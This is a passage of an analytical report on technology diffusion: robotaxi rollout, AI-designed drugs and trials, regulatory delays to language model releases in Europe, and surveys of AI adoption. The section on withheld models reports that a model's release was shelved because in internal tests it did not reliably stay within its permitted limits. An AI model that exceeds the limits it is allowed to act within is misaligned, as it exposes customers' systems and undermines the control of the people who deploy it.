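New York law is a much firmer barrier. The state allows companies to test self-driving cars only with a specialist behind the wheel, and testing in New York City needs approval from both the city and the state, a city spokesperson told Khalifeh (2026) for *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* The city does not require a permit for Tesla's tests because it classes the software as driver assistance, not an autonomous system.

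Waymo began testing eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn in the summer of 2025. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Stopped Testing Robotaxis In New York City, So What Now?* reports that its permits expired on 31 March 2026 and the tests stopped. But Streetsblog's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* later described testing with drivers as under way in New York City and Buffalo, so it is unclear whether Waymo has resumed testing.

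New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changing state law to let municipalities such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots, with a $1 million fee for each participating company. She withdrew the plan in February 2026 after unions and legislators opposed it. Two legislators also introduced a bill to ban robotaxis, and Waymo now funds a group that campaigns to legalise them.

The delay in New York is harder to measure than the one in San Diego, where Waymo could keep testing while the CPUC considered its request. When its New York City permits ended, Waymo had to stop the testing it would need before opening a service. It had no service ready for approval there, and even if the state legalised driverless taxis now, it would probably still need months of preparation.

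Waymo has yet to show that its system transfers abroad, since all 15 of its service areas are in the United States. In October 2025 it announced plans for a London service in 2026, but Asianet Newsable (2026) still listed London as a future market in August. London traffic drives on the left, so familiar manoeuvres such as turning across oncoming cars are mirrored. Waymo also plans to open in Madrid in 2027 and will again start by having human drivers map the streets, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

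### Rides and crashes

Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by August 2026, and the company aims to reach one million by the end of the year. These are company figures, but data from California's regulator support their scale. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. Most of Waymo's rides therefore still seem to be in California, and the newer cities have expanded its service area far more than its ridership. Nearly half of the miles its cars drove in the state were without a passenger, so total mileage is a poor measure of how much people use the service.

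By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company was adding about 50 million each quarter. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

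The difference in injury crashes is too large to be chance, but it depends on how Waymo constructs the human comparison from police records. The company's researchers published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Peer review checks their method but does not make the analysis independent. There is much less evidence on deaths alone. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three over the full distance in the newer analysis.

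The safety figures cover only Los Angeles, San Francisco, Atlanta, Austin and Phoenix, and none of the six cities in the first table. This is their most important limit as evidence of transfer. The figures show that the cars have done well where Waymo has the most experience, but not whether they are equally safe in newly opened cities. That would require separate crash rates for the newer cities, which will be uncertain until the cars have driven many more miles there.

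### Construction zones and local objections

The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on US Route 101, and the next day another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

Waymo had paused freeway rides and issued a recall earlier in the year because of similar problems. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It changed its software and resumed the rides in the summer, but the changes evidently did not cover every situation.

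Waymo responded to a ban in California by also suspending freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). When software transfers easily to new cities, its faults transfer too and can affect every city that uses it.

The company said that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and described the episodes as "largely isolated". Its average safety record is good, but most miles involve no construction zone, so a dangerous weakness in these zones could have little effect on the overall crash rate, especially if no worker has yet been hit. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

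Local objections concern safety and jobs. San Diego's transit agency told the CPUC that stalled cars could block buses and trolleys, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco as an example. It also worried about the taxi trade and wanted cities to have a say in whether robotaxis operate there. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, though the timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo is the cause.

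Waymo replied that the transit agency had not challenged its safety plan, and that the CPUC had already rejected local vetoes because they would create rules that varied from place to place. CPUC staff agreed that the objections were outside the scope of their review. They received 29 letters in support, including some from cycling groups and organisations for blind people. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘I feel safer around a Waymo.’* (2026), a blind rider in San Francisco who has taken 644 Waymo trips said the service had allowed her to travel in a car by herself for the first time.

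## Drug discovery

A new medicine can take more than a decade to go from the choice of a target to proof that it works in patients, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024). By comparison, Waymo took ten months from announcing a San Diego service to carrying its first riders there. AI seems to have shortened the early part of drug development, in which chemists look for a molecule worth testing. Much of the remaining time is spent on trials, and better software can't shorten the year that doctors may need to see whether a lung disease has slowed.

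### What a protein's shape leaves unsolved

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does, so chemists who know the protein's shape can design molecules to fit it.

Much of the work of developing a drug remains even when the shape of its target protein is already known, as rentosertib shows. Insilico Medicine is developing this experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of untreated patients within two to three years. Rentosertib blocks a protein called TNIK, whose shape other scientists had already worked out with X-rays. Insilico's AI used that shape to propose molecules, and the early ones bound to TNIK very tightly. But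 laboratory tests showed that the liver would clear them quickly, that they interfered with enzymes that process other drugs, and that they barely dissolved. Chemists had to improve all three properties before they had a usable drug.

*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* treats rentosertib as evidence that structure prediction and laboratory chemistry work well together when the target mostly keeps one suitable shape. However, even a perfect prediction of TNIK's shape would not have shown whether blocking it helps people with IPF, or what dose they need. The right dose can be hard to find even late in development. In October 2026, only the lower of two doses of admilparant, another IPF drug, met its trial's main goal (Gardner, 2026, *Bristol Myers dips on ‘confounding’ lung drug results*).

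### Where the years go

A company first picks a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. Chemists then make and test molecules until they have a candidate good enough for formal safety studies. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time from target to candidate at three to five years.

After testing a drug for toxicity in animals, the company runs three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in a fairly small group of patients, and phase 3 tests the benefit in a larger group, often for longer. A regulator then reviews the evidence. Historically, 40% to 65% of drugs have succeeded in phase 1, according to *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (HT World, 2024). The phase 2 rate is about 40%, according to *Insilico’s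 AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025).

Many trials must last long enough for the disease to change measurably. Psoriasis, a skin disease, can clear visibly within weeks, so trials of a new pill for it could measure their main results after 16 weeks. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) progresses slowly and unevenly, and rentosertib's phase 3 trial will treat each patient for 52 weeks.

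Recruitment adds to this. The trial's lead investigator expects three to four years from the start of phase 3 to approval "under favorable conditions", according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Each patient's treatment takes one year. The other two or three years cover recruiting 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, analysing the results, preparing an application and waiting for the regulator. Insilico gives no breakdown, but recruitment probably takes a good part of that time because IPF is rare (about 7 new cases a year per 100,000 people in the United States).

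Regulatory review can be much shorter than the trials. The cancer drug lirafugratinib received priority status from the FDA in March 2026 and approval in September, according to Elevar Therapeutics (2026), though ordinary reviews take longer. Companies also need time between getting trial results and applying for approval. The Japanese company Takeda had positive phase 3 results for its psoriasis pill in December 2025 but had not yet applied by June 2026, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

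### Rentosertib from target to patients

Insilico's software ranked TNIK first of five candidates by combining data on gene activity in patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, trial records and grant applications. People had already narrowed the search to kinases, a large family of proteins, and to novel targets that small molecules could reach.

Treating TNIK as a target in IPF was new. The lead investigator goes too far in saying that nobody had linked it to fibrosis before, because Ren and colleagues cite earlier work connecting it with several processes that drive fibrosis.

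Insilico tested its target-finding method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it picked targets that drug companies took up later. The test shows that the method can predict which targets companies will pursue, but not that those targets work in patients.

Insilico Medicine had a drug candidate after 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years, and finished its first tests in people after 30 months. Its *AI Meets IPF* claims that the company now takes an average of 13 months to reach a candidate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development from Empirical Screening* warns that the 18 months, and a reported cost of about $150,000, are the industry's own figures.

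After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. It randomly assigned 71 people with IPF in China to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The table's figures come from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

| Treatment | Patients | Patients with serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|
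| Placebo | 17 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 7 |

The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9) in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml (95% interval −116.1 to 75.6) in those on placebo. The 98.4 ml is the change from the patients' starting point, though some accounts report it as the gain over placebo.

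The difference between the two groups is about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% range of −11 to 248 ml, so the trial doesn't rule out that the drug has no benefit. *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* notes that the three approved IPF drugs only slow the disease. A drug that restored lung capacity would be a remarkable advance, which is another reason to wait for a larger trial.

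The researchers judged that treatment caused few of the serious adverse events, but seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, an existing IPF drug. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed the trial, compared with 88% on placebo. If the patients who left were doing worse than those who stayed, the average gain could be too high.

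Insilico treated the first phase 3 patient in September 2026. The trial compares rentosertib with placebo, and its main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. With 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment, it should show much more clearly whether the drug helps patients. All the centres are in China, so the trial won't show whether the result holds elsewhere. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a separate phase 2a trial planned for 60 patients in the United States.

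### What "AI-designed" means

Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, is much closer to the market. Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics in 2022 for $4 billion upfront, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. In two phase 3 trials with 1,801 patients, about 70% of those who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In a third trial, more than 35% had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate with Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. Takeda says the FDA has accepted an application for zasocitinib and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

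BioSpace describes zasocitinib as "designed with AI", but the phrase covers less of the drug's development than it does for rentosertib. The pill blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation that Sotyktu also blocks, so AI did not have to find a new target. Nimbus designed the molecule with Schrödinger, a company best known for software that uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Zasocitinib's results are good evidence for designing molecules by computer, but not for using AI to choose targets.

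Neither drug had been approved by late 2026. Whether any AI-designed drug had been approved depends on how broadly the term is defined. The FDA (2026) approved lirafugratinib for a rare bile duct cancer on 23 September. Its original developer, Relay Therapeutics, is known for using long computer simulations of how proteins move. Anyone who counts zasocitinib as AI-designed could reasonably count lirafugratinib too. If the term requires generative AI, the first such drug to reach phase 3 is rentosertib, according to Insilico, and it is probably at least three years from approval.

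### An early count of successes

By December 2023, 24 molecules discovered with AI had completed phase 1 trials and 21 had succeeded, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*. This 88% success rate is well above the historical range. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, similar to the rate for other drugs. The figures come from an analysis by Boston Consulting Group researchers. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth presents them as a sign that AI's benefits are starting to appear in trials.

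Chance alone probably doesn't explain the phase 1 result, because the 95% interval for 21 successes out of 24 is about 69% to 96%. Selection effects might explain it. Before 2020, most AI-related drugs in trials were existing molecules that AI had matched with a new disease, and many had probably already passed safety tests. AI companies may also have favoured well-understood targets, while the historical average covers drugs of every kind. A count of completed trials can also miss drugs that companies quietly dropped.

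The phase 2 figure is even less reliable. If it came from ten molecules, for example, four successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. High-profile failures include Exscientia's cancer drug EXS-21546 and BenevolentAI's dermatitis drug BEN-2293. Commentators such as Dubach, who calls phase 2 a "wall" in a 2026 blog post, still rely on the 2024 analysis.

A gap between the phases would make sense. A company can test thousands of molecules in the laboratory to see which ones dissolve and which ones damage cells, and these tests produce plenty of training data for software. Phase 2 depends more on whether the target matters in the human disease, and each new answer to that question requires a clinical trial.

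### Faster design or better prediction

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach the market, four of them in discovery. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls to nine years, a saving of 25%. By Amdahl's law, even instant discovery would cut the total by only a third.

If 50% of candidates pass phase 1, 30% of those pass phase 2, 60% of those pass phase 3, and regulators approve 90% of the remaining drugs, then 81 of 1,000 candidates reach patients. The table compares faster discovery with better results in phase 2.

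| Invented scenario | Years to approval | Approvals per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 81 |
| Discovery takes one year instead of four | 9 | 81 |
| Phase 2 success rises from 30% to 40% | 12 | 108 |

The last row has a third more approvals, assuming the other success rates stay the same. But if AI merely helped weak drugs pass phase 2, more of them would fail in phase 3. A company could also raise its success rate by avoiding difficult diseases, which wouldn't help patients who have them.

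Faster design also lets a company start more projects. Insilico had nominated nine candidates in 2026 by late August, a record for the company. At the original success rates, it would take 1,333 candidates to get the 108 approvals that 1,000 candidates would yield if phase 2 success rose to 40%. That would mean 1,333 phase 1 trials and 667 phase 2 trials, rather than 1,000 and 500. The extra trials cost money and need patients, who are scarce in a disease like IPF. Where trials are the bottleneck, better prediction is probably worth more than faster design, though it is also harder to achieve. Insilico itself says that its gains in speed and cost don't matter if its drugs fail in trials.

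### Shorter trials

The law requires most of this testing, so a government could in principle speed up drug development by requiring less. But letting companies sell drugs after phase 1 would do a lot of harm, since more than half of the drugs that reach phase 2 fail there. More promising proposals change the trials or the review only where evidence from smaller trials or earlier results is good enough.

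The FDA already approves drugs for some rare cancers based on small trials in which every patient takes the drug. In May 2026 it approved Bizengri for an ultra-rare bile duct cancer, under a pilot programme that speeds up reviews (FDA, 2026). All 19 patients in the supporting trial took the drug, and seven (36.8%) responded. The evidence for lirafugratinib came from a combined phase 1 and 2 trial, in which tumours responded in 46% of patients for a median of 11.8 months.

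Small trials without a comparison group can work here because tumours seldom shrink on their own, so doctors can attribute shrinkage to the drug. Few other treatments exist for these cancers, and a large trial would take years to enrol. But the results of these small trials are uncertain. Seven responses in 19 patients are consistent with a true response rate between about 19% and 59%, and shrinking tumours don't prove that patients live longer.

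The same approach would be unreliable for IPF. In November 2026, Rein Therapeutics (2026) published 12-week results from 24 patients in another IPF trial, without revealing who was taking the drug and who a placebo. Individual changes in forced vital capacity ranged from a 338 ml gain to a 349 ml loss, and a third of the patients improved. Without a placebo group to compare against, nobody could tell how many would have improved anyway.

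Keeping the placebo group but shortening the trial from 52 weeks to 12 would save up to 40 weeks per patient. Some evidence supports using an early measure. An analysis of placebo patients from 12 IPF trial cohorts, cited by Rein Therapeutics, found that those whose lung capacity had fallen by more than 5.7% in three months had 2.6 times the risk of death of the other patients. But a measure that identifies the sickest patients may not show whether a treatment works. A drug could raise lung capacity for 12 weeks without affecting survival. To justify the shorter trial, researchers would need several completed trials of different drugs showing that the drugs with larger effects at 12 weeks also helped patients more after a year or longer.

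## New models delayed or withheld by law, export rules or their developers

The delay caused by law is easier to measure for language models than for drugs. A company can release a model in one country months before another, and because the model is equally capable in both, the gap can't come from a lack of capability. Drug trials take years partly because nobody knows in advance whether the drug works, so it is hard to say how much of the wait comes from the law. A chatbot also doesn't have to learn local streets, unlike a robotaxi, which needs local testing and sometimes a permit before it opens in a new city.

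The gap can still have causes other than law. A company may lack the computing power to serve more customers, or its product may not yet support the local languages. The comparison also detects only delays that differ between countries. If a developer delays a model equally in every country, the gap is zero, however long the delay.

### 375 releases in three markets

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares release dates in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The table shows how often releases reached Europe later than the United States, or were never released there.

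| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to a model while it ranked first on Epoch's index | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

Meta had the highest rate of the four, so the other three companies together must be below the average. If Meta made a quarter of the releases, for example, the others' EU rate would be 6%. A European business that relied on OpenAI or Google would then have faced a rate of delays well below 11%.

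Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models. For example, OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in late 2024, but Fortune (2025) reported in January that people in the EU and the UK still couldn't use it.

Delays have generally become rarer. GovAI suggests that the companies built up their legal departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere as they turned from research to business. Regulators also clarified how data protection law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, the study found no public release that was late or missing in either market.

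Five months is a short period, though. At the study's average pace, the four companies would have made about 20 releases in that time. If each release still had an 11% chance of delay in the EU, the chance of seeing no delays would be about one in ten. The longer decline is better evidence of improvement than the recent months without delays.

### Assigning a cause

GovAI found 68 instances of delay or non-release and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each. It attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. That leaves three without a stated main cause.

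A model that came late to both markets probably counts as two of the 68 instances, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to 67. If so, the study examined 750 combinations of model and market, and regulation was the main cause of a delay in about 7.5% of them.

The causes are less certain than the dates because companies rarely publish their internal reasons, and a company short of computing power may prefer to blame the law. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says regulation was not necessarily the only cause in the 56 cases. Its report was not formally peer reviewed. Internal launch plans would show more clearly whether a product was otherwise ready to launch.

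Release delays differ between the EU and the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks the EU enforced its laws more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. This suggests that delays depend on how regulators act as well as on the text of the law. Language could also explain part of the difference, since a product that works only in English is ready for Britain before it is ready for most of the EU.

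### Why data protection came before the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 before chatbots based on large language models existed, requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data. Developers train these models on huge amounts of internet text that includes people's names, opinions and private details, and for years it was unclear what legal basis would cover this. A company could release its model and risk an investigation, or wait for regulators to clarify the rules.

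GovAI found that training on personal data was the main difficulty. That would help explain Meta's high rate, because its social networks are full of personal posts. It would also fit the trouble with images and sound, since a face or voice can identify someone even when no name appears.

The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models came into force only in August 2025 and so covered just ten of the study's 96 months. The EU could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study period ended. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). In May 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's deadlines but kept its framework for scrutinising the most powerful systems (Jordamøn, 2026, *LLMs on Lockdown*).

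Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* reports that companies blame a wider set of laws, commonly citing the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, alongside data protection. The two accounts may cover different products. Fortune's list of late European launches includes AI features from Apple and Microsoft, and neither company is in GovAI's study.

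### What a count of releases leaves out

Counting delayed and withheld models gives a week's delay the same weight as a permanent refusal, and a flagship chatbot the same weight as a small research model. Suppose a company launches a chatbot 70 days late for 20 million people and never releases a research model that 5,000 people would have used. Each counts as one instance, but the chatbot's users lose 1.4 billion person-days of use, while the researchers lose about 1.8 million in the first year.

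Even those totals overstate the harm, because most people can use another model in the meantime. They lose only the difference between the model they wanted and the best one available. For Claude 3 Opus, that difference was probably small for many businesses, because the 71-day delay in the EU affected only the web app. Developers there could build products on the model through its API from the same day as Americans.

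The count also leaves out any benefits of the rules. A company may have used the extra weeks to delete personal data or give users a way to object. GovAI wants governments to weigh the aims of regulation against the risk of losing access to models, but its study measures only that risk.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

To measure how losing access to a model affects users, researchers need a case in which access changed suddenly and for reasons unrelated to those users. Italy's data protection authority created one when it blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

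*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) both compare the work of Italian programmers on GitHub, the code-sharing website, with that of programmers in neighbouring or similar countries.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
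| Period | Four working days before and four during the block | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Effect of the block on output | No significant change overall | 6.4% lower |
| Less experienced programmers | Produced more | Lost the most output |

The 6.4% loss amounts to a little over one working day per programmer in a four-week month. Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers took up fewer new programming languages during the block. They argue that four days is too short to show the full effect, because software work goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. A programmer who loses ChatGPT on Monday may not get stuck until the following week.

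That could explain why only the longer study found an overall loss, but it doesn't easily explain the opposite results for beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave less experienced people code with errors they didn't spot, or that it distracted them. On a typical day about 23% of these users did some productive work on GitHub, and the block raised that share by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this increase is weak after correcting for testing many outcomes at once, but the evidence that project owners accepted more of the beginners' changes is stronger. Beginners might do well for a few days without the chatbot and then fall behind, but neither study tested this.

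*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early version of the first study, reported a much more dramatic result, a fall in output of about 50% in the first two business days. That figure refers to the chance of publishing a software release, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and only among users who had listed an organisation on their profile. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so forecasters should use the later one.

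People began looking for a way around the block almost at once. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Italy appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than expected without the block. The effect faded over the next three days, which suggests that people soon found what they needed. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, was never blocked.

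Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so these workarounds probably helped people at home more than people in offices. If many programmers kept using ChatGPT, both estimates understate its value, though Bonabi and colleagues found that the workarounds were unlikely to have changed their results much.

The 6.4% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a similar block today. Programmers now depend on AI far more, as METR found when it recruited for its second trial, but they also have many more rival products to switch to. The Italian result also can't be applied directly to the delays in GovAI's count, because losing a tool that people already use is different from waiting for one they have never had.

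### Restricted access and export controls in 2026

The newer barriers come more from the United States and from developers than from European regulators. In early 2026, according to GovAI, companies released GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind only to selected organisations, under what it calls trusted-access programmes. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, so its developer may want defenders to have it first.

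These programmes make the release date ambiguous. A chosen company has the model months before its competitors, so a forecast of "when the model becomes available" could be right for that company and wrong for the rest. Comparing countries doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the programmes exclude most American firms as well as most European ones. The share of European organisations among those selected would be a better measure of Europe's disadvantage.

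According to GovAI, American export controls, which limit the supply of sensitive technology to other countries, led Anthropic to withdraw both Claude Fable, which had been widely available, and the trusted-access version of Mythos. The cause is clearer here than in most of the 56 regulatory cases, because both models were already in use, so unfinished technical work is unlikely to explain their withdrawal. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

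A withdrawal can also do more damage than a late release. A company that has built a product on Fable has to replace the model at short notice, while a company still waiting for it has nothing to replace. Anthropic has since released new versions of both models, including Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so the withdrawal did not end either line. But new versions alone don't show that every European customer has regained access, and the length of the interruption should be measured separately for each country.

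In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits on what it was allowed to do in internal tests. OpenAI later introduced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

No law appears to have forced that decision, and a comparison between countries would show no delay. The delay was due to a technical fault in the product. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been capable of the work, but customers can't safely give an agent access to their systems if it ignores its limits. Customers waited roughly from the planned October release until GPT-6.2 Astra arrived, though some of that time may have gone into making the successor more capable, which OpenAI would have had to do anyway.

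## How fast AI is spreading, and the dispute over what limits it

Survey estimates of AI adoption vary widely. The US Census Bureau's figure for American businesses was 25% in late October 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey's figure for organisations was 89% in May and June of the same year. People who expect AI to change most work within a few years and people who expect it to take decades can each cite a survey that suits their view, so it matters what each survey counts.

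### The Census question and its three wordings

The U.S. Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and about 20,000 replied each time in late 2025. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), this wording was not aimed at simple tasks such as drafting emails. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its adverts now counts as using AI.

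The new wording sharply raised reported AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that use under the old question grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a final level of about 9.6%. Two months later, the first result under the new question was 17.3%. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share went from around 12% to around 30%, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). A chart that joined the two series would show a rise that came mostly from the change in wording.

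The new question stayed the same for almost a year, so its results can be compared with each other. The table shows some of these results, from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Two weeks ending | US businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 25 January 2026 | 18.9% |
| 19 April 2026 | 19.8% |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |

Growth seems to have sped up. The share of American businesses using AI rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April and by 4.8 points in the next 24. If it kept rising at the later rate, it would reach half by early 2029, though adoption rarely grows at a constant rate for that long.

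In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The share of businesses answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among businesses that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the dip is weak evidence that any businesses stopped using AI. The new name is an obvious possible cause of the extra uncertainty, but nobody has established this.

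### Counting firms, jobs or workers

Allen compares the Census survey with two others from late 2025. One asks executives about their firms, and the other asks individuals about themselves.

| Survey | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Share of firms using AI | 18% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of employment at firms using AI | 78% |
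| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of employment at firms using large language models | 54% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Share of workers using generative AI for work | 41% |

A figure weighted by employment counts a firm with 1,000 employees a thousand times as heavily as a firm with one. This matters a great deal in the United States, where about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. The next table combines Allen's figures on firm size with Willison's rates of AI use for the months up to early October 2026. The rate for the smallest group is a simple average of the rates for four narrower groups.

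| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 22.6% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

These rates average 23% when weighted by number of firms and 34% when weighted by employment, although both averages use the same answers from firms.

Allen thinks the three surveys probably disagree mainly because they sample differently and use different units of analysis. But weighting explains only 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' 78%. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applied employment weights to the bureau's data for the same winter, the share rose from 18% to 32%. Much of the remaining gap may come from who answers and how they understand the question. Executives may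 know more about what their firms do, or they may feel pressure to report that they use AI. Allen also suggests that businesses may still read the Census question as being about substantial use, because the old wording was.

Managers may also not know whether their staff use AI. In the working paper, 41% of employment was at firms that reported their workers using AI for tasks. In the survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI themselves. Unless everyone at the firms reporting use was a user, some of the workers who used generative AI must have been at firms that reported no such use.

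McKinsey's 89% comes from a very different sample. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* describes 1,719 responses from 97 countries, weighted by each country's contribution to world GDP. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. Such organisations are a tiny fraction of the firms in the Census survey. An organisation counts as a user if it regularly uses AI in at least one business function, so a company of 50,000 people counts even if only one marketing team regularly uses AI.

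Far fewer organisations had gone beyond trying AI out. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 44% of the organisations using AI were scaling it across the enterprise, 34% were piloting it and 22% were experimenting. Those scaling it made up about 39% of all respondents. Asianet Newsable reports that a later McKinsey paper puts the share past the pilot stage at 46%. The long-run trend is unreliable because McKinsey has changed its definition of use several times. In 2017, an organisation counted as using AI only if it did so in a core part of its business or at scale.

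A selected sample can produce a high adoption figure even for tiny firms. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Census rate for firms with one to four employees was about 23%. Owners who join a business programme, stay in touch with it and answer its surveys are probably keener on new tools than most. Only 18% of the graduates who used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

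### Hours of use

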